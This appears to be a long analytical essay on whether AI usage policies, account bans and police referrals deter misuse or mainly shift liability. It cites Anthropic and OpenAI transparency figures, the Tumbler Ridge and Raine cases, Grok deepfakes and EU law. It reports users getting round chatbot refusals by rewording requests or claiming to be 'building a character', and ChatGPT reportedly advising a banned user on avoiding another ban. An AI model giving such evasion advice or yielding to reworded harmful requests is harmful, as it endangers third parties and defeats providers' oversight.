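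One commercial app dominated the Reddit posts until October 2025, when it changed its terms so that it could end its rewards programme and take back users' credits. Mentions of it then fell sharply, and many of the remaining ones were complaints about lost credits. Some users switched to other apps. The researchers counted mentions, not images, so they can't say how many people stopped making deepfakes. But fewer people were advertising the app to newcomers, so fewer casual users probably came across it.

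Refusals can prevent a lot of harm without deterring many people. Suppose 100 people ask an image editor for a forbidden picture and it refuses them all at first (the numbers are invented). Fifty give up. Twenty keep trying the same editor, and one of them gets the picture. Thirty go elsewhere, and 20 of them succeed. The refusals have cut the number of pictures from 100 to 21, although half the people kept looking for one. The company would overestimate the reduction, because its own records would show only one picture.

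How many of the 30 succeed depends mainly on what else is available. If the editor is the only strict one on the market, nearly all of them will succeed. If every well-known editor refuses, they will have to find a specialised app, persuade a stranger or learn to run a model themselves. Someone who wanted the picture on a dare will probably lose interest before doing any of this, but someone bent on revenge may keep going.

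## Account bans and reports to police: what company figures can show

Company records are also the main source of data on bans, the heaviest penalty a provider can impose by itself. Anthropic has published an unusually long series of ban figures, starting with 1.1 million banned accounts for late 2024 (Anthropic, 2025). Its latest report gives 11.4 million for January to June 2026, nearly eight times as many as in the previous six months (Anthropic, 2026).

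| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans reversed | Share of appeals that succeeded | Share of bans reversed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% | 0.14% |
| January–June 2025 | 690,000 | 35,000 | 1,000 | 2.9% | 0.14% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% | 0.12% |
| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% | 0.37% |

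In early 2026, about 11% of appeals against Anthropic's account bans succeeded, and the company reversed about 0.4% of its bans. These percentages are approximate because Anthropic rounds its figures and some appeals concern bans from an earlier period.

### Why the number of bans rose

Anthropic doesn't break the total down by reason, so the increase could have several explanations. Claude may have had many more users. If their number also grew eightfold, the share who were banned stayed the same. Anthropic may also now catch misuse that it used to miss. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) describes how the company updated its detection software after studying accounts it had banned.

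Automated sign-ups could explain most of the rise. Twenty operators who each opened half a million accounts would add 10 million to the total, even though only twenty more people were misusing Claude.

Anthropic also closes accounts for reasons that have little to do with harm. In August 2025, it gave violations of its usage policy as the only ground for action (Anthropic, 2025). By January 2026, it had added its consumer and commercial terms and its policy on supported regions (Anthropic, 2026). Under the regional policy, people in unsupported countries can lose their accounts even if their requests are harmless. Much stricter enforcement of this policy could explain the jump in 2026. The wider wording can't explain it alone, because Anthropic was already using that wording when it reported the 1.45 million bans for late 2025.

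A rise in account bans may mean that misuse has increased. But the number of bans would be hard to interpret even if every ban were for serious misuse, because it depends on both the number of offenders and the chance of catching them. Suppose a million people break the rules and the provider catches 10% of them, so it bans 100,000 people. The provider then improves its detection enough to catch 60%, and half of the offenders stop when they hear about it. It now bans 300,000 of the remaining 500,000. Bans have tripled while misuse has halved, but someone who saw only the bans would probably conclude that misuse had got much worse.

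The fall from 1.1 million to 690,000 in early 2025 could likewise mean that fewer people were misusing Claude or that Anthropic was catching fewer of them.

### Reports of child abuse material

Counts of reports to NCMEC, the American clearing house for reports of child abuse material, have the same weakness. OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* page lists 126,597 reports for the first half of 2026, covering 126,226 pieces of content, but does not give the number of banned accounts. Anthropic made 15,079 reports in the same six months.

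OpenAI's total is more than eight times Anthropic's, but this doesn't mean that OpenAI's users misuse its products more often or that its detection is better. Neither company gives the number of users or uploads alongside its total, and the two products attract different requests. For example, ChatGPT generates images, and OpenAI reports people who request forbidden images as well as people who upload them.

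The number of reports Anthropic makes depends heavily on how it detects abuse. Most of its reports, 12,614, came from hash matching, which compares a digital fingerprint of an uploaded image with fingerprints of known abuse material. Another 2,018 came from software that recognises uncatalogued abuse images. A further 193 concerned grooming, trafficking, imminent danger to a child and similar cases. Anthropic did not classify the remaining 254.

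Reports based on hash matches are a poor guide to the demand for AI-generated abuse material, because a match shows that someone uploaded an existing image, not that they asked Claude to produce anything.

Anthropic reported 613 pieces of content in early 2025 and 5,005 in late 2025. It has since switched to counting reports instead of pieces of content, and has added a second detection method alongside hash matching. The new method can't account for most of the growth, because hash matching alone produced 12,614 reports in early 2026. More users, more uploads or wider use of hash matching might explain it.

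The reports are still valuable to the police and to the children in the pictures, because a report can help to identify a victim even if it deters nobody.

### Warnings in the EU reports

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires online services to publish figures on how they moderate content, in a standard format. OpenAI's *2025 EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report Cover Letter* explains that the company reports warnings under the heading for suspensions of service, so the total under that heading doesn't show how many entries were warnings and how many were suspensions. OpenAI also counts each action separately, so removing one item and closing the account behind it counts as two actions.

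Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026) covers May to December 2025 and only the Claude.ai features subject to the Act. Anthropic notes that the official templates don't always suit a service like Claude, which is understandable because the Act mainly concerns content that people share with others, and most chats stay private. The report's overview describes how the company detects violations but not what users do after a warning.

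OpenAI must already hold much of the relevant information. According to its EU report for 2024, a user's earlier violations affect the penalty, so the company has to record them.

### Figures that would tell us more

The most useful figure for companies to add would be the share of people who break the rules again after a first warning, alongside the same share for similar people who weren't warned. The comparison is essential because people may stop without a warning. In a trial on Twitter, most people who wrote one offensive reply didn't write another during the trial, whether or not they saw a prompt.

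OpenAI has a good opportunity to measure what an offer of help adds to blocking a request. In *Strengthening the fight against online child sexual abuse*, OpenAI announced on 16 November 2026 that it was releasing interventions that interrupt harmful behaviour and point people towards help. It could block forbidden requests for everyone but at first show the offer of help to only a random half. The Pornhub study couldn't separate the effect of the message from the effect of the block.

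Companies could also publish the number of forbidden attempts per active user. Suppose a service with 100 million users records 1 million attempts in one half-year, or 10 per thousand users. In the next half-year, it has 200 million users and records 1.5 million attempts, or 7.5 per thousand. The rate has fallen by a quarter even though the total has risen by half. The rate would mean little unless the company also estimated how many attempts its filters missed and reported how many different people made the attempts.

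Companies find it harder to measure how many people return after a ban, because the most skilful go unnoticed. A company can still estimate the number if it has two ways of recognising people who return. Suppose it identifies 1,000 of them from payment details and 800 from device records, with 400 on both lists. The device list then includes 40% of the people on the payment list. If it includes the same share of everyone who returns, the total is about 2,000, of whom the company has found 1,400. The real number is probably higher, because someone careful enough to use a new card is more likely to use a new device too.

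According to *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI has promised to publish a safety report every six months from early 2027, with data on how well its safeguards work. It has not committed to publishing the number of bans, and it will decide for itself which findings are meaningful.

### The Tumbler Ridge shooter's second account

The worst and best-documented case of someone returning after a ban is that of an 18-year-old who killed eight people, six of them at a secondary school, in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. OpenAI had banned the shooter's ChatGPT account eight months earlier.

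In a letter to Canada's minister for artificial intelligence, O'Leary (2026), a vice-president of OpenAI, writes that an automated system detected the Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers. According to the letter, they considered both whether it broke the usage policy and whether to tell the police. OpenAI closed the account but saw no "credible and imminent planning", its threshold for a referral. Mother Jones (2026) reports that staff, some of whom had been alarmed by scenarios involving gun violence, debated the case before company leaders decided against contacting the police. OpenAI contacted the Canadian police only after the attack, according to the Vancouver Sun's *RCMP confirm police were contacted about Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT* (2026).

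The shooter had a second account. OpenAI had a system for spotting banned users who come back, but O'Leary says the company discovered this account only after the shooter's name became public.

The contents of the second account are less certain. In September 2026, Mother Jones published an article by its editor Mark Follman, who told CTV News that he had reviewed "significant portions" of the chat history. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises 'serious questions' about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) summarises his findings. The shooter reportedly told ChatGPT about the ban, and the chatbot explained the reason for it and gave advice on avoiding another. It sometimes refused later requests about violence, but the shooter got round some refusals by repeating or rewording the requests. Violence remained a subject of the chats until the day of the attack.

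OpenAI declined to answer Follman's questions, including one about whether its systems ever flagged the second account. The Canadian Press (2026) notes that the article doesn't describe its sources. British Columbia's privacy commissioner has ordered OpenAI to hand over documents, and The Canadian Press reported in October that the company was challenging the order in court.

If Follman is right, the ban neither kept the shooter out nor deterred them from coming back. It apparently made them more careful, which is the least helpful form of restrictive deterrence for a provider. The ban may even have made the danger harder to see. While the first account was open, OpenAI had a single record of someone whose conversations had worried its staff. Afterwards, the same person used ChatGPT through another account, which OpenAI had not connected with that record.

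The case can't show how often bans fail, though. OpenAI learned about the second account because its owner had become known for killing eight people. If another user was banned in June 2025 and stayed away out of fear or shame, nobody would have written about it. Nobody knows, either, whether a police visit in June would have prevented the attack the following February.

OpenAI has since changed its rules. O'Leary writes that the company would report the same account to the police if it found it today. OpenAI no longer requires a user to have mentioned a target, a method and a time before it considers a referral, and specialists in mental health and behaviour help with difficult cases. The company also promised to improve its detection of people who return and to set up direct contacts with the Canadian police. Futurism reports that Sam Altman, its chief executive, apologised to the town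 for not alerting the police about the banned account.

### Anthropic's study of 832 banned accounts

Guru and colleagues analysed a larger set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score based on the user's apparent intent and skill, how much Claude could help, and the actual or likely damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

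The share of serious cases can rise because less serious ones disappear, so this increase doesn't show that bans fail to deter attackers. Suppose Anthropic had banned 400 such accounts in the first half, of which 132, or 33%, were medium risk or higher. If fear of a ban then put off 164 of the 268 low-risk users, the same 132 would make up 56% of the remaining 236 accounts. That matches the actual rise in the share, with no increase in the number of serious attackers.

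Guru and colleagues don't suggest that this happened. They think the number of people using AI for cyberattacks is growing, and that better detection may explain part of the change in risk. They chose accounts with enough detail to analyse rather than a random sample. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025 alone, so the 832 accounts make up less than 0.06% of that year's bans.

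The study also has no data on what users did after their bans. It treats each account as a separate attacker, so a person who came back under another name could appear twice. Anthropic is well placed to check whether banned users returned, because its investigators already collect technical traces that link operations.

Other reports suggest that a ban is a minor setback for professional attackers. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes criminals who stole API keys, the codes that give a company's software access to Claude. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organisations. If Anthropic had banned the account behind the key, the company that owned the account would have suffered the immediate loss. The attackers would have needed another stolen key, which is not much of a deterrent to people who steal keys in bulk.

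Anthropic says that these are its most notable cases and not typical misuse. They are strong evidence about a few very determined groups, some of which can also turn to other models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* describes people who use several AI models at different stages of one operation. We can learn little from this evidence about a student who loses an account for trying to make a nude image from a classmate's photo. A ban may well frighten that student, but no company has published what such people do after they are banned.

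### More than 200 reports to the police

Being reported to the police is a much more serious threat to a user than being banned. Rijo reports that OpenAI made over 200 referrals to police between July and September 2026 but did not give an earlier figure for comparison, name the countries involved or state the number of arrests. OpenAI says the referrals are helping to disrupt violent plots and cites two news stories.

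One case concerns a Brazilian farmer accused of discussing with ChatGPT plans to kill his eight-year-old son and attack police officers. OpenAI told the FBI, which passed the information to Brazil. Brazilian authorities held the man for 54 days, then released him with an electronic tag and an order to stay away from his son. He denies guilt. His lawyer complains that OpenAI handed over only what his client had typed, not ChatGPT's answers.

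The same point came up in Florida, where police arrested a 25-year-old man in May 2026 who had repeatedly told ChatGPT that he would kill his former girlfriend. IT之家's *佛州一男子向ChatGPT描述“杀害前女友”计划，OpenAI报案了* (2026), a Chinese news story based on reporting by USA Today, says the police received two months of his messages without ChatGPT's replies. The officer who read them thought they showed planning and rehearsal rather than vague venting. The man had also been harassing the woman directly, and she had kept screenshots. In August he pleaded guilty to three charges and received eight years' probation.

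A case is harder to judge without the chatbot's replies, because a violent message may mean something different if the chatbot had suggested writing fiction or encouraged the user to go further.

In Florida, OpenAI's report may have protected the woman by leading the police to her. That would be prevention rather than deterrence, since the threat of a report, if the man knew about it, hadn't stopped him from writing the messages. Any deterrent effect would have to come from other people hearing about such cases. OpenAI has hundreds of millions of users, so 200 referrals in three months amount to at most one per million users. The chance of being reported is far higher for someone who describes a plan to kill, but nobody outside the company can say how high.

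Police can also obtain chats by requesting them. Under its 2026 policy, OpenAI discloses user data in response to valid legal process, or if it believes in good faith that someone is in danger of death or serious injury. It received 794 government requests in the first half of 2026, up from 309 in the previous six months. Users therefore have reason to worry about the police even if OpenAI's own systems detect nothing.

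Anthropic also refers some users to the police, but less is known about its practice. In a blog post, *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, the consultant Brinsa (2026) counts two referrals within six weeks, one over an alleged threat to the company's chief executive. Brinsa complains that Anthropic has published no threshold for either referral.

### People who stop talking

Reporting violent plans to police is an awkward deterrent because it is meant to prevent violence, but users trigger a report by telling a chatbot about their plans. Someone who fears being reported can avoid it by giving up the plan or, more easily, by not telling the chatbot about it.

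虎嗅网's *第一个被AI 报警抓进去的人* (2026), a Chinese article on the Florida case, argues that people who need help may censor themselves if they know that the company is watching, so the risk stays hidden. It compares this with the old dilemma of therapists, who owe their patients confidentiality but may have to warn someone a patient threatens.

Whether a chatbot helps someone who discloses violent thoughts depends on how it responds. If a man admits such thoughts about a former partner, the chatbot might give him calm advice and the number of a crisis line, or it might agree with him. If he stays silent, neither can happen, and OpenAI loses its chance to notice.

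The fear can also spread to users who threaten nobody. According to TechNadu's *ChatGPT Conversations May Be Reviewed and Sent to Police If Deemed ‘Dangerous’*, OpenAI said when it described its reviews that it was not referring cases of self-harm to the police, out of respect for people's privacy. That policy is sensible, but suicidal users can benefit from it only if they know about it, and many people will have heard instead that the company reads chats and calls the police. Al-Sibai's *People Are Furious That OpenAI Is Reporting ChatGPT Conversations to Law Enforcement* describes the angry reaction to the announcement.

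Anger online is weak evidence that people changed what they typed, and no company seems to have published data on whether they did. After a widely reported arrest, a provider could count how many users ask lawful but sensitive questions, such as those about intrusive thoughts or a violent partner, and compare the trend with questions about cooking. A drop in only the sensitive questions would suggest a chilling effect. The comparison would work best in a country where the arrest was big news, using a country where hardly anyone heard of it as a control.

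Lowering the threshold for referrals would make the problem worse, because serious plans are so rare. Suppose a hypothetical service has 100 million users, 100 of whom are seriously planning an attack. Its software flags 90 of them and wrongly flags one in 10,000 of the other users. That makes about 10,000 false alarms, so fewer than 1% of the flagged users are dangerous. Human reviewers can dismiss most of the false alarms, but if they wrongly refer even 2% of them, police may visit about 200 harmless people. A company that had just missed a future killer might still think that worthwhile, and so might many of its users. But users can't judge the trade-off without knowing how many referrals are mistaken, which OpenAI has not disclosed.

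### Bans that should not have happened

Data on mistaken bans is better, but still limited. Anthropic reversed 42,000 bans in early 2026, about 25 times as many as in the previous half-year, while the number of bans grew eightfold. The share of appeals that succeeded roughly tripled. Anthropic may have made more mistakes as it banned more people, or its reviewers may have become more lenient.

The reversals probably understate the number of mistaken bans, because only about 3.5% of banned accounts appealed. If 10.6% of all bans were mistaken, the same share as among appealed bans, there would have been about 1.2 million mistakes. That is almost certainly too many, since an innocent customer has more reason to appeal than someone running thousands of automated accounts. The true figure is likely between 42,000 and 1.2 million. Anthropic could narrow this range by having staff re-examine a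 random sample of bans that nobody appealed and publishing the result.

Mistaken bans are unfair, and they can also weaken deterrence. A user deciding whether to break a rule compares the risk of a ban if they break it with the risk if they don't. Suppose the account is worth $50 to them. If rule-breakers face a 1-in-5 chance of a ban and everyone else faces none, breaking the rule adds an expected loss of $10. If people who follow the rule also face a 1-in-20 chance, breaking it adds only $7.50.

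The real risk to an ordinary user is surely much lower than 1 in 20, so it should have little deterrent effect unless people greatly overestimate it, as some may. The Reddit user who believed in a hidden "ban" counter thought harmless requests could use up an account's allowance. Someone who believes that has less reason to distinguish harmless requests from forbidden ones.

A novelist whom OpenAI mistook for a would-be killer could lose access altogether, because a ban can extend to a user's other accounts. An honest customer who accepts the ban and waits for an appeal may stay locked out longer than a fraudster, who will probably try another email address.

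## Whether usage policies mainly shift liability

A rule that changes almost nobody's behaviour can still be worth a lot to the company that wrote it. Critics of usage policies argue roughly as follows:

1. Few users read the policies.
2. The users who do the most harm ignore them.
3. When somebody comes to harm, the provider cites the policy in its own defence.
4. So the main effect of a usage policy is to move blame and cost from the provider to its users.

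Whether a usage policy mainly shifts liability depends on its effect, not its purpose. A company may write a rule to reduce abuse, and its lawyers may rely on that rule years later. A clause that lawyers drafted purely for legal protection may also deter a few people. Evidence of a company's intentions, such as an internal email, therefore wouldn't settle the question.

The first premise is sound, since nearly everyone in the NameDrop experiment missed a clause about handing over a first-born child. American courts still generally enforce online terms that users haven't read, as long as the users had reasonable notice of them and did something to accept them, such as clicking a button. The most persuasive part of the argument is therefore that a policy can bind millions of people who never open it without deterring any of them.

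The second premise depends on who does the most harm. No evidence suggests that a written policy has any effect on professional fraudsters. But people who misuse a tool only once also do a lot of damage together. Users with only one successful request each accounted for about 44% of the forbidden Grok cases that Fontana and colleagues found, though some of them probably made other pictures that the sample missed. X's rules already prohibited what these users did and didn't stop them, but it is unknown how many other people the rules did stop.

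The third premise is a matter of public record, but it doesn't establish the conclusion by itself, because a company can cite its policy and still lose in court. The argument also requires the premise that citing the policy leads courts to make the company pay less or leads injured people to give up on suing.

### The clauses that move costs

A list of prohibited uses moves no money by itself. It makes certain conduct a breach of contract, which gives the provider grounds to close an account and to argue later that the user was at fault. Other clauses, usually in the general terms and not in the usage policy, deal with the money:

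| Clause | What it does | Whom it can bind |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited uses | Makes conduct such as creating "non-consensual intimate content" a breach | The user |
| Disclaimer | Has the user accept that the output may be wrong or unsuitable | The user |
| Liability cap | Limits what the user can recover from the provider | The user |
| Indemnity | Makes the customer cover the provider's costs if someone else sues over the customer's use | The customer, often only if it is a business |

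OpenAI's disclaimer bars users from relying on output as the only source of truth, and the company quoted it in its defence in a lawsuit, according to TechSpot. In the US terms it published in December 2024, OpenAI capped its liability at the greater of $100 or what the user had paid for the service in the previous twelve months. Those terms required only businesses and organisations to indemnify OpenAI.

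Suppose an advertising agency pays $25 a month for an image editor under terms like these, and an employee uses it to make a sexual picture of a model without her consent. She sues the provider and wins $200,000. The cap doesn't reduce her award, because she never agreed to it. The provider can use the indemnity to demand the $200,000 from the agency, but if the agency has only $30,000, the provider bears the other $170,000. If the software had instead ruined the agency's own campaign and cost it $200,000, the cap would limit the agency's claim to $300.

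An indemnity is worth only as much as the customer can pay, so a student's would be worth very little. Indemnities from the businesses that OpenAI vets for security work are worth more, and these have no upper limit.

The agency's indemnity could also reduce misuse. An agency that has to pay for what its staff do with the editor has a good reason to supervise them, and it can do so much more easily than the provider can. Moving a cost to someone who knows about it and can prevent the harm is a form of deterrence. The critics contrast shifting liability with deterring misuse, and they are right to do so when costs fall on people who don't know about them or can do little to prevent the harm.

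### OpenAI's answer to the Raine family

Adam Raine died by suicide in April 2025, at age 16. His parents sued OpenAI that August, arguing that ChatGPT had coaxed him into killing himself. According to Futurism, OpenAI replied in November that his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use" had caused or contributed to the harm.

OpenAI cited terms that require parental consent for users under 18 and prohibit using ChatGPT for suicide or self-harm or bypassing its safeguards, according to *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*. It also cited the clause limiting its liability. The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports the company's claim that ChatGPT directed the teenager, Raine, to sources of help more than 100 times, and that he disguised his intentions to get round the warnings.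 His parents agree that he saw several messages with a hotline number, but say he got past them easily, for example by pretending that he was "building a character". Their lawyer accuses OpenAI of releasing the model despite concerns about its safety.

American defendants usually list every defence they might want, because they can lose the right to use one they leave out. This may explain why OpenAI cited violations of its terms of service in its defence, which PC Gamer found hard to believe in such a case. The filing confirms the third premise, but it doesn't show how much weight OpenAI puts on the terms or whether a court will give them any.

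The terms may even hurt OpenAI's case. Its lawyers called Raine's use "unforeseeable", but a company that forbids a use by name has evidently foreseen it. ChatGPT also referred Raine to help more than 100 times, which suggests that it repeatedly detected the danger.

Raine's age is another difficulty for OpenAI, which can't assume that its terms bound him. California generally lets minors cancel their contracts, and if a minor dies, the heirs can cancel them. The family might not succeed on this point, because courts have sometimes held young people to online terms when they kept using the service.

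A rule against using ChatGPT for suicide makes little sense as a deterrent for someone in Raine's position. A teenager in despair is unlikely to worry about losing an account, and closing it would also end the messages about getting help. The rule is much more reasonable for someone who uses ChatGPT to write messages urging another person to self-harm. This example supports the critics best of those discussed here, because the wording covers both cases and so lets the company treat a user in danger as a rule-breaker.

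Lawsuits against OpenAI have multiplied since then. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* (2026) describes several families who are learning in a San Francisco court whether the law can hold the company responsible. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against the company in a single week in October 2026. An attorney general enforcing state law hasn't agreed to OpenAI's terms, so the liability cap in them doesn't limit the fines a state can seek.

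### X, xAI and the people in the pictures

X took a similar position on Grok outside court. Ars Technica noted that X did not apologize for how the tool worked, but blamed users and threatened to treat them like people who upload illegal content. That comparison is convenient for X, because someone who uploads a picture already has it, whereas Grok made these pictures at a user's request and posted them from its own account.

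In American law, Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects a website from most liability for content that someone else provided. The companies may have that protection if a Grok picture counts as the user's content, but not if it counts as their own. Lawyers disagree about how the rule applies to generative AI, and X can't settle the question by declaring the user responsible.

When Ashley St. Clair, one of the women in the pictures, sued xAI in New York in January 2026, the company sued her in Texas. It argued that its terms required her to bring any claim there, the Associated Press reported. Her complaint was about pictures that other people had requested, but she also had an account. A clause like this makes suing more expensive and more frightening, which may persuade some victims to give up, though it doesn't decide who was at fault. Nobody has counted how many give up,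 and a count of court rulings would miss them.

xAI has had less success in two other cases. A federal judge in California refused to pause a proposed class action by women whom Grok had shown in sexual situations, or to move it to Texas, according to Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred*. That decision concerned where and when to hold the case, not whether xAI is liable.

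The other case concerns a Minnesota law, which took effect on 1 August 2026, against tools that "nudify" pictures of real people, making them appear naked. The fines of up to $500,000 per violation fall on the companies behind the tools, as TechSpot's *Elon Musk's xAI fails to block Minnesota law banning AI-generated nudify apps* (2026) explains. With the Trump administration's support, xAI asked a federal court to suspend the law on free speech grounds, but the judge refused.

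Klasfeld (2026), in *Musk's company loses fight on 'nudification' ban*, quotes the judge's account of the state's reasoning: "curtailing user violations after harmful images are circulated is not enough". X's threat in January relied on acting after the fact in this way. The ruling is preliminary, and the judge left the free-speech questions for later. Some civil liberties groups with no stake in Grok think parts of the law go too far.

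### People who never agreed to the terms

A contract binds only the people who agree to it. If the student from the earlier example makes a sexual picture of a classmate, the student's agreement with the provider can't reduce any damages the provider owes her. The same is true for a customer whose bank is deceived by a fraudster, or the owner of a hacked computer. Most of the misuse that usage policies forbid harms people like these, so the cap and the disclaimer do little to protect the provider from claims over it.

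The classmate would still have to show that the provider did something wrong and that this harmed her, which can be difficult for reasons unrelated to the terms. After a mass shooting at Florida State University in April 2025, a woman sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had encouraged the attack. Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports the company's response that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone. A provider with no usage policy could make the same arguments.

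The policy can still help the provider if a jury divides the blame. Suppose a jury awards the classmate $200,000 and puts 80% of the fault on the student, partly because the provider clearly forbade the picture. In some American states and for some kinds of damages, each defendant then pays only its own share, so the provider pays $40,000 and the student owes $160,000. If the student has only $5,000, the classmate never receives the remaining $155,000. The fourth statement in the argument is therefore wrong about who ends up paying, because the classmate bears most of the loss even though the jury put most of the blame on the student.

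### Foreseeable misuse and the missing guard

Under California product-liability law, misuse is a complete defence only if it was so extraordinary that the maker could not reasonably have foreseen it. Foreseeable misuse doesn't excuse an unsafe design, though a jury can reduce an award if the injured person was partly at fault.

A warning doesn't excuse an unsafe design if a safer one was practical. A metal press with a sign saying "Keep hands clear" still needs a guard, because tired workers will reach in anyway. The American Law Institute, whose summaries of the law often guide judges, concluded in 1998 that a maker who can reasonably design a danger out of a product should generally do so rather than rely on a warning that leaves much of the danger in place. It also concluded that disclaimers and waivers generally don't defeat claims by people injured by defective new products. If courts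 apply that principle to chatbots, terms of use will give AI companies little protection, even against claims by users who accepted them.

For an image editor, the rule against sexual pictures of real people is the sign and the filter is the guard. Suppose that without either, users would make 1,000 such pictures a year, and that the written rule prevents 50 of them. A filter that costs $300,000 a year would stop 900 of the remaining 950. If the average picture does $5,000 worth of harm, the filter prevents $4.5 million of harm. A provider that relied on the rule alone would have a hard time defending its design. (The numbers are invented, and the harm to a person in such a picture is very hard to price.)

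Under contract law, it largely doesn't matter whether people read the terms, but a warning about a dangerous product has to reach the people who use it. A sentence in a separate document that almost nobody opens is a poor warning. A provider that proves people don't read its policy weakens its own claim to have warned them.

Courts have not yet settled whether these rules cover AI output, because the rules developed for physical goods and courts have often refused to treat ideas or words as products. In May 2025, a federal judge in Florida allowed product-liability claims against the chatbot company Character.AI to proceed, but only as far as they concerned the app's design and not the ideas it expressed. The case, which also followed a teenager's suicide, later settled, so no jury decided whether the design was defective.

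European law is clearer. The EU's new Product Liability Directive applies to products, explicitly including software, put on the market after 9 December 2026. It doesn't let a company use a contract to exclude or limit its liability to an injured person. According to its preamble, a warning can't make an otherwise defective product safe.

### A duty on the provider in the EU

The EU has also made some safeguards compulsory. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act to prohibit AI systems that produce sexual material of children, or realistic intimate pictures, videos or audio of identifiable people without their explicit consent. The Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include this prohibition. The Council, which represents national governments, added it in March 2026, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*. It has applied since 2 December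 2026.

A provider breaks the law in either of two situations:

- It supplies a system whose intended purpose is to make such material.
- It supplies a system that foreseeably and repeatedly can make such material without significant technical changes, and that lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards.

A nudification app is illegal under the first test, regardless of what its terms forbid. The student's image editor falls under the second test, and its provider must plan for foreseeable misuse, including attempts to bypass the safeguards. The provider must also correct misuse that it observes or hears about.

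The regulation's preamble lists "usage restrictions" as an example of a safeguard, along with refusal training, filters, abuse detection and ways to report a problem. But a provider's measures are adequate only if they match the state of the art and "demonstrably prevent or sufficiently reduce" the chance of forbidden material. A company that relied only on its usage policy would have to show that the policy works, and no provider has published a trial that could show this.

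A company that sells a system for making intimate images of consenting adults should have a reliable way to collect and prove the consent of the person shown. A tick-box like the ones voice-cloning services use would probably not be enough, because it records only what the user claims.

The rule is narrower than its popular name suggests. It doesn't cover pictures in which a person's intimate parts stay hidden, so most of the bikini pictures that Grok made in January 2026 would probably be outside it. *New AI Act Ban Takes Effect Today* (Jarovsky, 2026) explains that the rule also prohibits using a system to make forbidden material, but only for "deployers". The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. A student acting privately therefore seems to face no penalty under this part of the Act, though national criminal law may apply.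 X's threat in January, by contrast, put all the consequences on users rather than the provider.

It's unclear how reliable the safeguards have to be. The regulation gives no acceptable failure rate, and even OpenAI's checks missed a few forbidden pictures in its own test. The European Commission's guidelines may help, but they are still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to its *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

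Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. Jarovsky points out that the higher figure is the maximum for large companies, and the lower figure is the maximum for small and medium-sized ones. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could owe up to €700 million. A nudification business with a turnover of €2 million could owe at most €140,000, which may be less than its profits. The largest possible fines therefore apply to companies that already have filters and a reputation to protect.

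Much of the harm may come from small operators. Shultz, Heumann and colleagues (2026), in *Targeted and Ignored*, searched 200 websites for the names of all 720 members of the European Parliament shortly before the new rule applied. They linked 50 members to deepfake pornography in some way. Manipulated pictures of 8 of them, all women, were online at the time, and pages about 22 members combined their name and biography or portrait with a link to a nudification tool. Shultz and colleagues conclude that most of the harm is on small sites, often based offshore, where a European fine may be hard to collect.

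The Commission has started with how people find these tools. On the first day, it asked Google, Apple and Meta what they were doing to keep nudification apps out of their app stores, search results and other services. Individuals can also complain to the authorities or go to court.

Shultz and colleagues want to go further and make companies such as app stores, payment firms and hosts liable for failing to prevent the abuse. They take the idea from British law, under which a company can be guilty if someone working for it pays a bribe, unless the company had adequate procedures to prevent bribery. A written policy helps in that defence only if the company put it into practice. But extending this liability from a company's own agents to its millions of customers would be a big step, and cautious companies might cut off lawful businesses too.

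### What written rules are good for

A published usage policy can help settle disputes over closed accounts even if it deters no one. A provider that abolished its policy but kept its filters and staff would still have to decide whose account to close. A novelist who lost an account over a violent scene could then only ask for it back, whereas a published rule would let the novelist argue that fiction is allowed and give a reviewer a standard to apply. Users don't have to read the policy beforehand for it to help in this way, although a ban is fairer if they could have known the rule.

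Business customers probably read usage policies more closely than individual users do. A company that builds a homework app on OpenAI's models needs to know what to filter before pupils start using it, and it can lose access if it ignores a pattern of abuse. It may have a lawyer who reads the policies and staff who apply them. One careful reader at such a company could affect how the app handles requests from thousands of children who have never heard of OpenAI's policies. The first premise only concerns how many people read the policies, so it doesn't account for this effect.

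Written rules can also help a provider sue abusers. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had used stolen customer credentials to access its AI services, disabled the safeguards and sold the access to others, who made content including sexual images of celebrities. In *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft says that its terms forbid this, and that members of the group began to blame one another after a court let the company seize a website and unsealed the legal filings. This suggests that the lawsuit worried people who would have cared little about an account ban. But the case also relied on laws against hacking, which would have applied without a usage policy.

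A policy can also create duties for the company. American consumer law forbids deceptive claims, so a provider that promises to close abusers' accounts but doesn't may face action from a regulator. That risk gives providers a reason to keep their promises, but also a reason to word them vaguely.

These arguments support a clear list of prohibited uses, but they don't require a $100 liability cap, a distant court or a disclaimer for a teenager. A provider could drop those clauses and keep the rules, and its account bans would be just as fair. The critics' conclusion therefore fits the cost-shifting clauses in the general terms better than it fits the usage policy.

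### Telling a deterrent from a shield

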